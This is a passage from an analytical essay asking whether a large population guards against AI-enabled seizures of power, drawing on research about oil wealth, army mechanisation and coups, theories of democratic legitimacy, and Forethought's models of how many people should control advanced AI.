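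The evidence gives some grounds for hope for countries that are already democratic. Ross says oil's effect on existing democracies is unsettled, because there are so few oil-rich ones to study. In parts of the United States, Brazil and Argentina, windfalls helped elected local officials stay in office longer, which is a much milder effect than dictatorship.

But Norway is only a partial test of the danger. The Intelligence Curse counts it as a rentier state, yet most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and Norwegians staff the army and police. A government with oil money still has to pay people to do its work, whereas AI could provide the income and do the work too.

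In other respects AI might be less dangerous than oil. An oil field keeps its value for decades, while an AI company has to keep investing or lose its lead to a competitor. Much of the income from AI may also go to private companies before any reaches a government. Oil income did the same before the 1970s, when oil did little harm to democracy, but those companies were mostly foreign. A domestic company with most of a country's income could become a political power itself.

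A large population also makes it more expensive for a ruler to buy off his subjects with oil money. Both studies by Ross measure oil income per person because the ruler has to divide the money among them. An income of $50 billion a year comes to $10,000 each for five million people but only $500 each for 100 million. This protection would weaken if AI made a government so rich that it could easily pay everyone, and it would disappear if the government no longer needed to pay them. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that provide for their people, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable of all.

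### Mechanised armies had fewer coups

Earlier military machines seem to have made coups harder, although one might expect the opposite if replacing soldiers with machines makes coups easier. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, counted tanks and other armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers in armies around the world from 1979 to 2019. For an army with no such vehicles, the estimated risk of a coup attempt was 3.5 percent a year. For an army with about three per 100 soldiers, a higher ratio than in three-quarters of cases, it was 1.8 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 30 percent for the first army and 17 percent for the second.

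After allowing for military spending, income, type of government and recent conflict, the analysis found no clear effect of population size. This weakens the earlier evidence that coups are less common in larger countries.

The explanation treats a coup as a coordination game. Officers dread a battle between parts of their own army, and tanks would make it far more destructive. Tanks are also hard to hide and hard to manoeuvre in city streets, and they usually have to drive in from bases outside the capital. In Turkey in 2016, civilians stopped many of them by blocking the gates of their bases. All this makes it harder for plotters to persuade everyone that they have already won. Mechanisation had no effect on whether a coup succeeded once it had begun.

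Choulis and colleagues did not observe officers' fears directly, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern. Even if it is correct, it probably does not apply to fully autonomous weapons. A tank crew may be unwilling to shoot at another crew like themselves, but robots have no such reluctance unless somebody trains it into them. Small drones are also easier to hide than tanks, and civilians cannot block them at a gate.

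The result might partly hold if several commanders each controlled their own autonomous forces, because none could be sure of winning and a fight between them could wreck the capital. It would not hold if one person controlled all the weapons. The study measured machines per soldier in armies that still had plenty of soldiers, so it provides little evidence about an army with hardly any.

Mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, according to research that Choulis and colleagues cite, so a government that buys tanks may lower its risk of a coup but raise its risk of a rebellion. This weakness has favoured ordinary people, but cheap drones and constant surveillance could remove it.

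### If automation is only partial

People may remain necessary for a long time. Russia and Ukraine used huge numbers of drones in the war that began in 2022, yet each still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Robots need repairs, fuel and spare parts, and any people who provide these can also withhold them.

Partial automation may be enough for a coup, however. A small part of an army can sometimes take a country, so a plotter with a small autonomous force would only have to convince the other soldiers that resistance was hopeless.

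The remaining people may also be easier to control. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, considers riot-control robots that still need human operators. There would be fewer operators than there are riot police today, and their equipment would record what each of them did. They could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them. If 100 robots with ten operators replaced 100 officers, only a tenth as many people could refuse orders, and each would find it harder to do so unnoticed.

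Some people hope instead that courts, elections and democratic habits will outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners show that this is possible. Few of them work or could fight, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many rich democracies. Governments look after them because they vote and everybody expects the votes to count.

That expectation depends on other people, though. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in established democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and trust their colleagues to be loyal too. When robots replace those soldiers, the habit is lost unless someone builds it into the robots. Institutions can also fail quickly once they begin to weaken. Von Knebel cites research showing that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid a breakdown. Habits may therefore delay a capture of power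 for a good while, but it would be unwise to rely on them where nobody in power still benefits from keeping them.

### Jobs that only people can do

People may also keep their jobs because some customers will always prefer a human. The economist Alex Imas expects work to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human element. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs and live performers.

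In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Fernando Borretti doubts that this would preserve anyone's power. He points out that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. He suggests that a group has political power when it can both coordinate and threaten the state with violence or the withdrawal of essential work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and poor to coordinate. People in a world of advanced AI might communicate easily but have no essential work to withhold.

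A strike by nurses or childcare workers would be much more serious than one by podcasters, but the pressure it put on a government would depend on who suffered. Today a childcare strike keeps parents away from work, which costs their employers money and the government tax revenue. If the economy no longer needed the parents, the strike would hurt only families. A nurses' strike could cost lives, which would put great pressure on a government that has to win elections. A ruler who had abolished elections would have none to lose, and he could keep a private hospital for himself and his guards.

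Borretti raises the objection to his own argument that rich countries have moved steadily towards service work without becoming less democratic. He answers that the remaining workers still protect everyone else. About 80 percent of the French economy is services, but strikes in the other 20 percent can still paralyse the country, and in his view office workers benefit from the power of lorry drivers and dockers. He admits he does not much like this answer, because it is hard to disprove. It implies that a country could look healthy until the last essential job disappeared.

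The protection that a large population provides may disappear gradually, since some essential jobs will be harder to automate than others. If AI still depends on people to maintain power stations or make computer chips, those people could have a lot of leverage. But there would not be many of them, and a larger population would give a ruler more people who could replace them.

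## Democratic legitimacy and the number of people with a say

A ruler who doesn't need people's work may still have no right to govern them without giving them a say. If so, legitimacy might be a reason to want a large population even after automation. Research on population and electoral competition does not settle this question. In *Size and Democracy, Revisited*, Gerring and Zarecki (2011) argue that larger populations favour democracy in modern times, but they use "democracy" to mean only electoral competition. They expressly leave out equality, participation and deliberation, which are the subject of most theories of legitimacy.

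"More people" could mean that a government rules over more people, or that more people share in ruling. Three imaginary countries illustrate the difference. The first is a small democracy of 10 million people and the second is a large democracy of a billion, and every adult in both has a vote. The third is an oligarchy that also has a billion people, but 10,000 of them make all the decisions.

It is hard to believe that legitimacy grows in proportion to either the number of people ruled or the number who rule. The first would make the oligarchy more legitimate than the small democracy, and the second would make the large democracy about a hundred times as legitimate as the small one. India has over two hundred times as many people as Denmark, but few would say that its government has two hundred times the right to rule.

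### An equal say

People who share a country disagree about justice but still need common laws. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that they can still treat each other as equals in a way everyone can see, which he calls public equality. They do this by giving each person an equal say in making the laws and by guaranteeing everyone basic freedoms and a minimum of economic resources.

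Both democracies can meet Christiano's standard, which compares people with their fellow citizens. A single vote is much less likely to decide an election in the large democracy, but that is true of everyone's vote there. The oligarchy fails because 99.999 percent of its people have no say. It would still fail if its population fell to 20,000 and the same 10,000 people stayed in charge, even though half the population would then be in power.

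Christiano also uses an example to show why authority cannot come from adding up voters. In it, a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in one or two elections. Christiano thinks a court could rightly overturn this decision. His critic Corey Brettschneider holds that a democratic decision always keeps some weight, even when it violates someone's rights. Christiano replies that if it did, the weight of a decision made on behalf of a whole country would surely exceed the importance of one person's vote in one or two elections. His reply works equally well for a country of 10 million and a country of a billion.

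Christiano thinks that even with universal suffrage, a democracy loses authority if it has a persistent minority, a sizeable group that almost never gets its way. If 70 percent of voters in the large democracy always vote as a bloc, the other 30 percent have equal votes but hardly any influence. He suggests giving such a group partial self-government or strong rights to be consulted. A more varied population might avoid the problem if different people win on different issues, but it might also contain more groups that always lose.

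Size could even count against a large democracy's legitimacy. Christiano thinks an equal say is most clearly fair where people have roughly equal stakes in common decisions, because nearly all their basic interests are bound up together. He estimates that this is true of 80 to 90 percent of the population in many countries, but not in empires or very deeply divided federations. A country of a billion people is probably more likely than a smaller one to resemble an empire or such a federation.

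Christiano cites evidence that democracies with high participation and competition protect basic rights considerably better than authoritarian states do. A defender of the oligarchy might say that 10,000 well-chosen rulers would protect minorities better than a prejudiced majority would, but Christiano doubts that giving power to an even smaller minority could reliably cure oppression by a majority.

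### The power to contest decisions

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, bases legitimacy on freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person leaves them alone. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit calls this domination. A state can tax and imprison its citizens, so it dominates them unless they control it.

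In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit sets three conditions for this control. Citizens must share it equally, it must shape what the government does, and it must not depend on the government tolerating it. Elections alone cannot meet these conditions, so people must also be able to contest particular decisions through courts, the press, complaints and protest. Someone who loses out should have good reason to blame bad luck rather than the ill will of those in power.

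Suppose the government wants a farmer's land for a railway. In either democracy, she can appeal to an independent court, campaign with other farmers and vote against the government. In the oligarchy, she can only hope that the 10,000 choose to treat her well. Her freedom depends on having these powers, not on how many other people have them.

A large democracy has to do more than a small one to give its people ways to challenge decisions. If each country has one supreme court that hears 100 cases a year, a democracy of 10 million people has one hearing for every 100,000 people, while a democracy of 1 billion has one for every 10 million. The large democracy can add lower courts, and one ruling may protect millions of people, but a larger population doesn't by itself make it easier for anyone to challenge a decision.

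Pettit's last condition is the most important one for a world with advanced AI. Citizens' control has been more than a favour from their rulers partly because citizens could resist any attempt to take it away. Suppose AI systems replaced all soldiers and officials, and the few people who commanded those systems kept holding fair elections. Citizens would keep their votes, but only for as long as those few people allowed it. By Pettit's standard, the government would already have lost some legitimacy, however well it behaved.

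### A say for everyone affected

Within countries, limits on arbitrary rule and ways to hold the ruler accountable came well before votes for everyone. In *Global democracy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) points out that they were among the early steps towards democracy, but he also asks who should eventually get the vote. He defends the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it.

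In his chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin asks why people usually vote with those who live near them. Neighbours tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more subjects than strangers do, so where people lived used to be a good guide to who affected whom. Goodin thinks it no longer is. A government can hurt foreigners by waging war or dumping surplus crops on their markets, and many states now claim the right to prosecute people anywhere in the world for terrorism. He concludes that many foreigners should have a vote, at least on the laws that affect them.

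By this standard, the small democracy may fall short even though all its adults can vote. Suppose it dams a river that 40 million people in the next country depend on. If the dam affects everyone in both countries, only a fifth of the people affected live in the country that decides. Including the others would greatly increase the number of people with a say without any population growth. If the small democracy instead grew to 40 million through larger families, its neighbours would still have no say.

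People who already have the vote tend to resist sharing it, because each new voter makes their own votes count for less. Goodin recalls that before Britain's 1832 electoral reform, the radical *Poor Man's Guardian* expected the middle class to help workers win the vote once it had the vote itself. But after gaining the vote, middle-class people wanted to preserve institutions they had previously attacked.

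*Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, a collection of papers on who should have a vote, includes several critics of the principle. *Defining the demos* makes a different objection, that democracy is about people acting together, so having an interest in the outcome is not enough to earn a vote. It proposes instead limiting what a group may do to outsiders, just as a person's freedom does not include a right to injure others. In the dam example, a treaty guaranteeing the neighbours enough water might protect them better than votes in an election about many other things.

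Another difficulty is whether everyone affected should have an equal say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that this is not obvious if people's interests are what give them a say. A fisherman who could lose his living has more at stake in the dam than someone whose electricity bill would fall slightly. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, examine whether the principle permits or even requires votes of different weights. If it does, the number of people matters even less, because a million people with 50 units at stake each would outvote 40 million with one unit each.

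### Better decisions through many minds

These three accounts are mainly about how a government treats people. Some philosophers, among them David Estlund, think that legitimacy also requires a procedure that tends to produce good decisions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that including everyone tends to produce them. She says that nobody can pick the right experts in advance, because nobody knows which problems a country will face, and that the easiest way to have the right ideas available is to include everybody. This is the only one of the four accounts that gives the number of people a direct role.

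Landemore relies on a theorem from *Groups of diverse problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) about finding better options, whereas Condorcet's theorem is about voting between existing ones. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example, which is easier to follow with names added.

Suppose four possible policies are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can improve the 25-point policy to 50 and the 75-point policy to 100, but she can't improve on 50. Ben can only get from 50 to 75, and Carl can only get from 25 to 50. If each works alone, starting from a policy chosen at random, Ann does best, with an average of 75 points against 68.75 for each of the others.

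Now suppose they start with the 25-point policy. A team of people exactly like Ann gets stuck at 50, however large it is. Ann and Ben together reach 100, because Ann can get from 25 to 50, Ben from 50 to 75, and Ann from 75 to 100. Adding Carl, or a thousand people like him, makes no difference, because Ann can already do everything he can. A team improves when it gains a skill it lacks.

The general theorem needs a long list of assumptions:

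- Everyone ranks the options in the same way, no two options are equally good, and one is the best.
- Nobody ever makes things worse.
- Nobody can find the best option from every starting point, but whenever a group has not yet reached it, someone in the population can make progress.
- People take turns until nobody can improve the result.
- One type of person performs best on average, and extra copies of the same person add nothing.
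- The pool from which the teams come has an unlimited supply of each type.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random team includes everyone it needs to always find the best option. A team of top performers drawn from a large enough pool consists entirely of copies of the single best performer, who sometimes gets stuck on a worse option, so the random team does better.

Romaniega objects that this conclusion is already contained in the assumptions. He also objects to how Hong and Page illustrate it, with an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and chooses between 20 of the highest scorers and 20 at random. In real life the highest scorers are not copies of each other and may have many different skills, so the theorem does not show that the random 20 would beat them. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), had already called the arguments fundamentally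 flawed. Romaniega credits her with noticing that the theorem holds only if no two options are equally good, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. Without it, people might go back and forth between two equally good options and never reach the best one.

Hong and Page also used computer simulations. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated them and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* identifies conditions that favour random groups, including problems with many dead ends and many possible methods. Politics may well have both. But *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right, and politics has many such problems.

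The least realistic assumption for politics is that everyone ranks the options in the same way. Christiano's theory starts from the opposite assumption. People also often make things worse. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which people can block each other's suggestions. Under its assumptions, a less diverse but slightly more able group does better. He doesn't claim that his theorem describes real societies either, but it shows that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. That is a serious problem for an argument Landemore calls "entirely deductive".

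She also uses a result about predictions, which for squared errors is

error of the average prediction = average individual error − diversity of predictions

Diversity usually cannot change while everything else stays the same, so it may not be as useful as ability, even though this makes it look that way. Suppose that a bridge will cost $100 million and two people both predict this. Their average is right and their diversity is zero. If one of them changes her prediction to $140 million, diversity rises from 0 to 400, but the average individual squared error rises from 0 to 800. The average prediction is now $120 million, and its squared error is 400.

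A weaker version of Landemore's claim is still plausible, because people left out of a decision often know things that the decision-makers do not. The large democracy may therefore have an advantage when useful knowledge is very rare. If one person in 50 million has the crucial idea for solving a problem, the small democracy has about an 18 percent chance of including such a person, while the large democracy almost certainly has several. But somebody still has to notice the idea among a billion people's suggestions, and people in the small democracy can read about it in a foreign journal.

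The oligarchy might do surprisingly well on this account. Landemore favours replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones. If the 10,000 rulers were a random sample of the population, they would almost certainly include someone with any point of view held by at least one person in 1,000. If they served short terms and everyone had the same chance of selection, the country would also be much closer to giving people an equal say. An oligarchy of generals who had chosen each other would have neither advantage.

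### People who are never born

None of this shows that a country should have more people. Suppose that couples in the large democracy freely choose small families, and its population falls from a billion to 10 million over several centuries. At every point, each adult has an equal vote, can challenge the government and takes part in public debate. The country may have fewer ideas, but it has not excluded 990 million people, because they do not exist. Legitimacy seems to give a reason to include everyone who is alive, but not to create more people. This is the strongest objection to basing the case for a large population on legitimacy.

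Future people can't vote, but someone could vote on their behalf. In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel, who votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight that depends on how much the person has at stake. It is hard to say how the angel should vote when the decision determines whether the person will exist.

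If existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing, people who might never exist have nothing at stake, so their angels have no reason to vote either way and the objection stands. If existing can be better, the angels of people who would have good lives will vote for them to exist. Arrhenius shows that when votes are weighted in this way, the option with the largest total wellbeing always wins.

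Suppose the choice is between 10 billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each and 2 trillion people with one unit each, and nobody would exist in both cases. The second group's angels win by two trillion votes to one trillion, although the lives they vote for are barely worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius notes that one can treat the result either as a reason to reject this form of representation or as a new argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

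Suppose each possible person had a guardian angel who could vote on whether that person should exist. The angels would vote to create people whose lives would be good, even if those people would never have any power, and against creating people who would be miserable under a dictatorship. Even if one accepts this thought experiment, its argument for a large population rests on how good people's lives would be and is no longer political.

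Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, goes further and argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. One common reason for this view is that policies influence which couples have children and when, so they change who is born rather than making the same people better or worse off. But a lasting dictatorship would still dominate whoever lived under it.

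There are three replies to the objection, each with some force. The first is that a population may be small because a government has made it small. During India's state of emergency in 1975–77, officials used threats and the loss of benefits to push people into sterilisation, and doctors carried out about eight million operations in a single year. A government that no longer needed workers might let food supplies and hospitals fail. On Christiano's account, that would violate the economic minimum that everyone is owed. But the victims in both cases are people who exist. Romania's communist government also wronged existing people when it banned most abortions in 1966, nearly doubling the number of births within a year. These policies are illegitimate because of how they treat people, whether the population falls or rises.

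A larger population does not provide the wider consent that a decision might seem to need if it will bind people for centuries. Emmelhainz argues in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that any democratic theory of legitimacy should take future generations into account. Suppose a constitution will last 300 years, eight billion people are alive when it takes effect, and 100 million are born each year afterwards. Even if all eight billion have a say, they are only 21 percent of the people it will govern. If the population and the number of births were both an eighth as large, the figure would still be 21 percent.

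Being able to change the decision later helps more. Consulting people with many different values also helps, because views that are rare today may be common in 200 years. Someone can also speak for future people, as a public commissioner in Wales has done since 2016. A large population may make moral diversity easier to achieve, but only if people with unusual values are among those in power.

The third reply is that 10,000 people can't credibly claim to speak for a billion. Their credibility depends much more on how they were chosen and how varied the population is than on the population's size. A random sample of 10,000 would measure public opinion to within about one percentage point in a country of 10 million or a billion. A group that chose itself couldn't credibly make that claim, and it would be likely to miss more views in a more varied population.

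### How perceived legitimacy deters coups

A ruling group that lacks credibility is in danger because soldiers and officials have less reason to defend it. Perceived legitimacy can protect a government even from officers who care only about being on the winning side. After an election that everyone accepts, each officer knows who won and knows that the others know it too, so each can judge what the others are likely to do.

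The officer discussed earlier would join a coup if he thought its chance of success was above 51 percent. Suppose the plotters seize a radio station and their announcement multiplies his estimate of the odds of success by 1.5. If he initially put the chance at 50 percent, he now puts it at 60 percent and joins. If he initially put it at 20 percent because he expected most of his colleagues to stand by an elected government, he now puts it at only 27 percent and stays loyal. The same announcement leads to a different decision because the government's perceived legitimacy lowered his initial estimate.

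Something like this happened in April 1961, when four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. About three-quarters of voters had supported his policy of self-determination in a referendum that January. De Gaulle went on television and radio to forbid soldiers to help the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days.

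Citizens also need to agree on when to resist a ruler. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast described a ruler who can stay in power as long as one of two groups supports him. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. The groups could stop him by acting together, but they may disagree about what counts as going too far. A constitution helps by setting a clear limit, such as a fixed date for the next election, so that both groups know when to resist. A large and varied population may find it harder to agree on that limit.

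An election can do this equally well in the small democracy and the large one, as long as people trust the count and expect others to trust it. In the oligarchy, if 50 of the 10,000 rulers tried to remove the rest, most of the population would have little reason to defend one group against the other.

But a popular leader can exploit people's trust. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed congress with the army's help and suspended the constitution. In polls soon afterwards, about 80 percent of people approved.

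## How many people should hold power over advanced AI

Fujimori still needed an army, and his approval among most Peruvians helped him. A leader with powerful enough AI might need neither, and everyone else's safety would then depend on how many people controlled the AI and who they were. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to one million, assuming they differ from each other as much as two random people from the world's population.

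The estimate covers only how many powerholders would lead to the best use of distant galaxies' resources, in a future where AI has made those resources usable. "Best" means best by the moral view that the essay's author would hold after careful reflection. Someone with other values could use the same models with different numbers.

### Rare people with the right values

The first model has three kinds of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist term for people devoted to the good of all beings, want to fill the universe with flourishing life. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers, by far the most common, would be content with a good life for people in our own galaxy.

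An auction then divides up the universe. Easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours, so everything further away sells cheaply. Bodhisattvas and rivals buy the rest in proportion to their numbers, so if there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the bodhisattvas get a share of B/(B + R). In the model, this share is the value of the future.

If each powerholder has probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the chance that N powerholders include neither is (1 − p − q)ᴺ, and the distant galaxies then go to waste. If there is at least one, each such person is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the bodhisattvas' expected share. Putting these together gives

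expected value = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ)

The middle column of the table uses Forethought's example, in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Number of powerholders | Both rates are 1 in 10,000 | Both rates are equal but unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 42% |
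| 1 million | 50% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 50% |

Increasing the number of powerholders from 100 to 10,000 makes an enormous difference, but increasing it from 100,000 to eight billion makes almost none. Once a group is large enough to include a few rivals and a few people devoted to everyone's welfare, adding more people makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

Nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those start with the right moral intuitions. The result ranges from one in four to one in a million. The right-hand column shows the average if the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. In that column, each tenfold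 increase in powerholders adds about 8 points, and the gains stop at around a million powerholders.

Having more powerholders helps here only because people trade. If the powerholders split the universe equally and each did as they liked with their part, bodhisattvas would on average control one ten-thousandth of it, whether there were ten powerholders or ten billion. With trade, a single bodhisattva can buy everything the easygoers don't want. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses how far groups with very different moral views could get by compromising and trading.

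The model's results are much less encouraging if rivals are common. With one rival in 100 people and one bodhisattva in 10,000, the expected value never rises above 1 percent, and 100 powerholders are enough to get most of that.

### Goods that many people want a little

Even if hardly anyone puts the common good first, many people may care about it slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is about things that people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to distant poverty, but not enough to pay for alone. Suppose that each person's satisfaction is

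spending on their own projects + m × everyone's spending on the shared good

where m is how much they value the shared good relative to their own projects. If N people each spend one unit on themselves, each gets a satisfaction of 1. If they all give it to the shared good, each gets m × N. They therefore gain by agreeing to give when N is at least 1/m.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy and value their own projects a thousand times as much as the shared good. By pooling their galaxies for the shared good, each ends up a thousand times as satisfied. With only 500 people, pooling would leave each half as satisfied, so they would refuse.

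The moral diversity essay guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. On that guess, a group of 1,000 has a 50 percent chance of being large enough, a group of 10,000 has a 67 percent chance, and a group of a million is certain to be. Forethought doubts that m is often much smaller, because a preference that weak may not be a preference at all, and because people might find a better deal with a smaller group who share more of their values. The earlier essay, however, gives an example in which people value their own projects five billion times as much as the shared good, and it calls ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. This is the only argument in the two essays for having billions of powerholders.

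Agreement is hard to reach, though, because each person does best by letting the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would void it. If each of 10,000 people has a 99.9 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 22,000. If the contract needs only 90 percent of them to sign, each person can hope to be among those who don't pay. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor could not find a voluntary arrangement that solved the problem, and they think a government with the power to tax is the best available answer.

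Without a binding agreement, spreading power could even make things worse. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus a tenth of the square root of what everyone spends on the shared good, so each extra unit of spending adds less than the last. A sole owner of all the world's wealth would put about 1 percent of it into the shared good. Ten thousand equal owners who could not coordinate would put in a total of 0.0001 percent, because each would have a much smaller fortune and more pressing uses for it. With a binding agreement, they would put in 99 percent.

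These results depend on people's preferences. Many donors today seem to give a fixed share of their income no matter how much good it does, and for such people, neither the number who hold power nor agreements among them would change anything. People could also agree on a bad cause, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

### Argument between equals

Powerholders might also improve each other's values. A dictator may have nobody around him who dares to disagree, and a small group of close colleagues may not be much better. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one, or several like-minded groups instead of one. A coup by company executives and government officials together may therefore be less bad than a coup by either group alone.

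A larger group is also more likely to include someone with an unusual moral view that the others would accept if they understood it. That person could use AI to develop the view and try to persuade the others. According to the essay, this is a reason to add powerholders up to about 10,000. A group larger than that would probably already include someone curious enough to have AI look for the best case for every known moral view, and even invent new ones. If one person in 10,000 would do this, a group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

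People without power can argue for unusual views too, but they may lack access to the best AI, and powerholders may ignore them. The benefit also disappears if each powerholder talks mainly to a flattering AI. If they all consult similar systems, those systems may influence them in the same direction, as happened to participants in the DeliberationBench experiment.

### When one person can ruin everything

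All this assumes that the worst powerholder can only waste their own share. Forethought also considers "destroyers", who could ruin the future for everyone. One might start a wasteful race to seize distant galaxies or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy the universe as it spread. If each powerholder has probability d of being a destroyer, and a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, the first model becomes

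expected value = p/(p + q) × ((1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − d)ᴺ)

With bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each and destroyers at one in a million, this gives:

| Number of powerholders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 27,000 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 18% |
| 10 million | 0.002% |

Adding a powerholder to a small group is almost entirely beneficial, because the group probably has no bodhisattva and without one it has almost nothing to lose. A large group almost certainly has one already, so another person adds only the risk of a destroyer. The best number of powerholders in this case is about 27,000.

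That number changes relatively little with how common destroyers are. It would be about 5,500 if they were a hundred times as common and about 50,000 if they were a hundred times as rare. Forethought guesses that their rate lies between these extremes and concludes that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000.

The paper also argues that one person probably couldn't do this much damage, because the other powerholders would see the danger coming and could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system. It therefore gives the destroyer model less weight than the others in its overall estimate.

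### Powerholders and population

The models assume that powerholders are as varied as a random sample of humanity, but a group that seized power would almost certainly be less varied. If 10,000 powerholders belong to 100 close-knit groups whose members all share the same values, they count as only 100 people in the first model, and the expected value falls from 43 percent to 1 percent. The kind of person who seizes power also matters. If bodhisattvas are half as common among such people as in humanity as a whole, and rivals are just as common, the most that any number of powerholders can achieve falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

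Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher than its models suggest. The models don't account for the unfairness of extreme concentration of power, or for the fact that many of the ways to bring it about, such as coups, are illegitimate and favour the wrong people. They also assume that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good, and the case for variety probably gets stronger if that assumption is wrong. The results depend heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is.

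Even if the right number of powerholders were much higher, that would be no reason to want a large population, because the models include only powerholders. A million powerholders would be one in 8,000 people alive today, and a country of ten million could supply them. If the world's population fell to two billion, as Spears and Geruso project, a million powerholders would still be only one person in 2,000.

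If the world has too few people to guard against a capture of power, the shortage is in the number who have power over AI. 80,000 Hours reports that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, but few of them have much influence over how companies build and use AI. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

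The models also don't account for legitimacy. In the imaginary oligarchy discussed earlier, 10,000 people rule a population of a billion. If the rulers were as varied as a random sample, the oligarchy would score 43 percent in the first model, not far below the 50 percent for a democracy in which all billion share power. Most people would see a far larger difference between the two.

### The case for very few controllers

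A minority view is that as few people as possible should hold power over the most capable AI. Seth Herd (2026) argues for this at length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than people. Herd assumes that it will do what it is told and that one person or a small group will control it.

Herd first argues that absolute power would be safer than the kinds of power rulers have had before. Past rulers risked death if they lost their position, needed their subjects' land and labour, and had advisers with good reasons to lie to them. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks such mismanagement has killed far more people under dictators than malice has. He also says Russian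 nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money, and only rarely because they enjoyed cruelty.

A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe, immensely rich and well informed. Herd believes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. This ruler could make everyone prosperous at almost no cost, so even a little goodwill would be enough. Herd also writes that "secure power probably purifies", as he expects the ruler to grow wiser over decades or centuries of reflection, with honest advice from the AI and criticism from other people.

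His second argument is that spreading such AI widely would be worse. He compares the AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because someone could use it to invent new weapons or build still more capable AI. His earlier essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so each has reason to fear the rest. Preventing attacks might take constant surveillance of every workshop and data centre, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid.

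Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the risk of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent. He says he is very uncertain and does not call the arrangement safe. He would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better. He also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and a group directed by the public would be better still.

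A 1 to 10 percent risk is very high when the harm could be permanent and affect everyone. No data supports that estimate, but if it is right, it is a strong argument for sharing power. Suppose ten people decide by majority and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being as bad as Herd fears. The chance that six or more of them are that bad is about 1 in 7,000. It would be much higher if one cruel leader picked the other nine.

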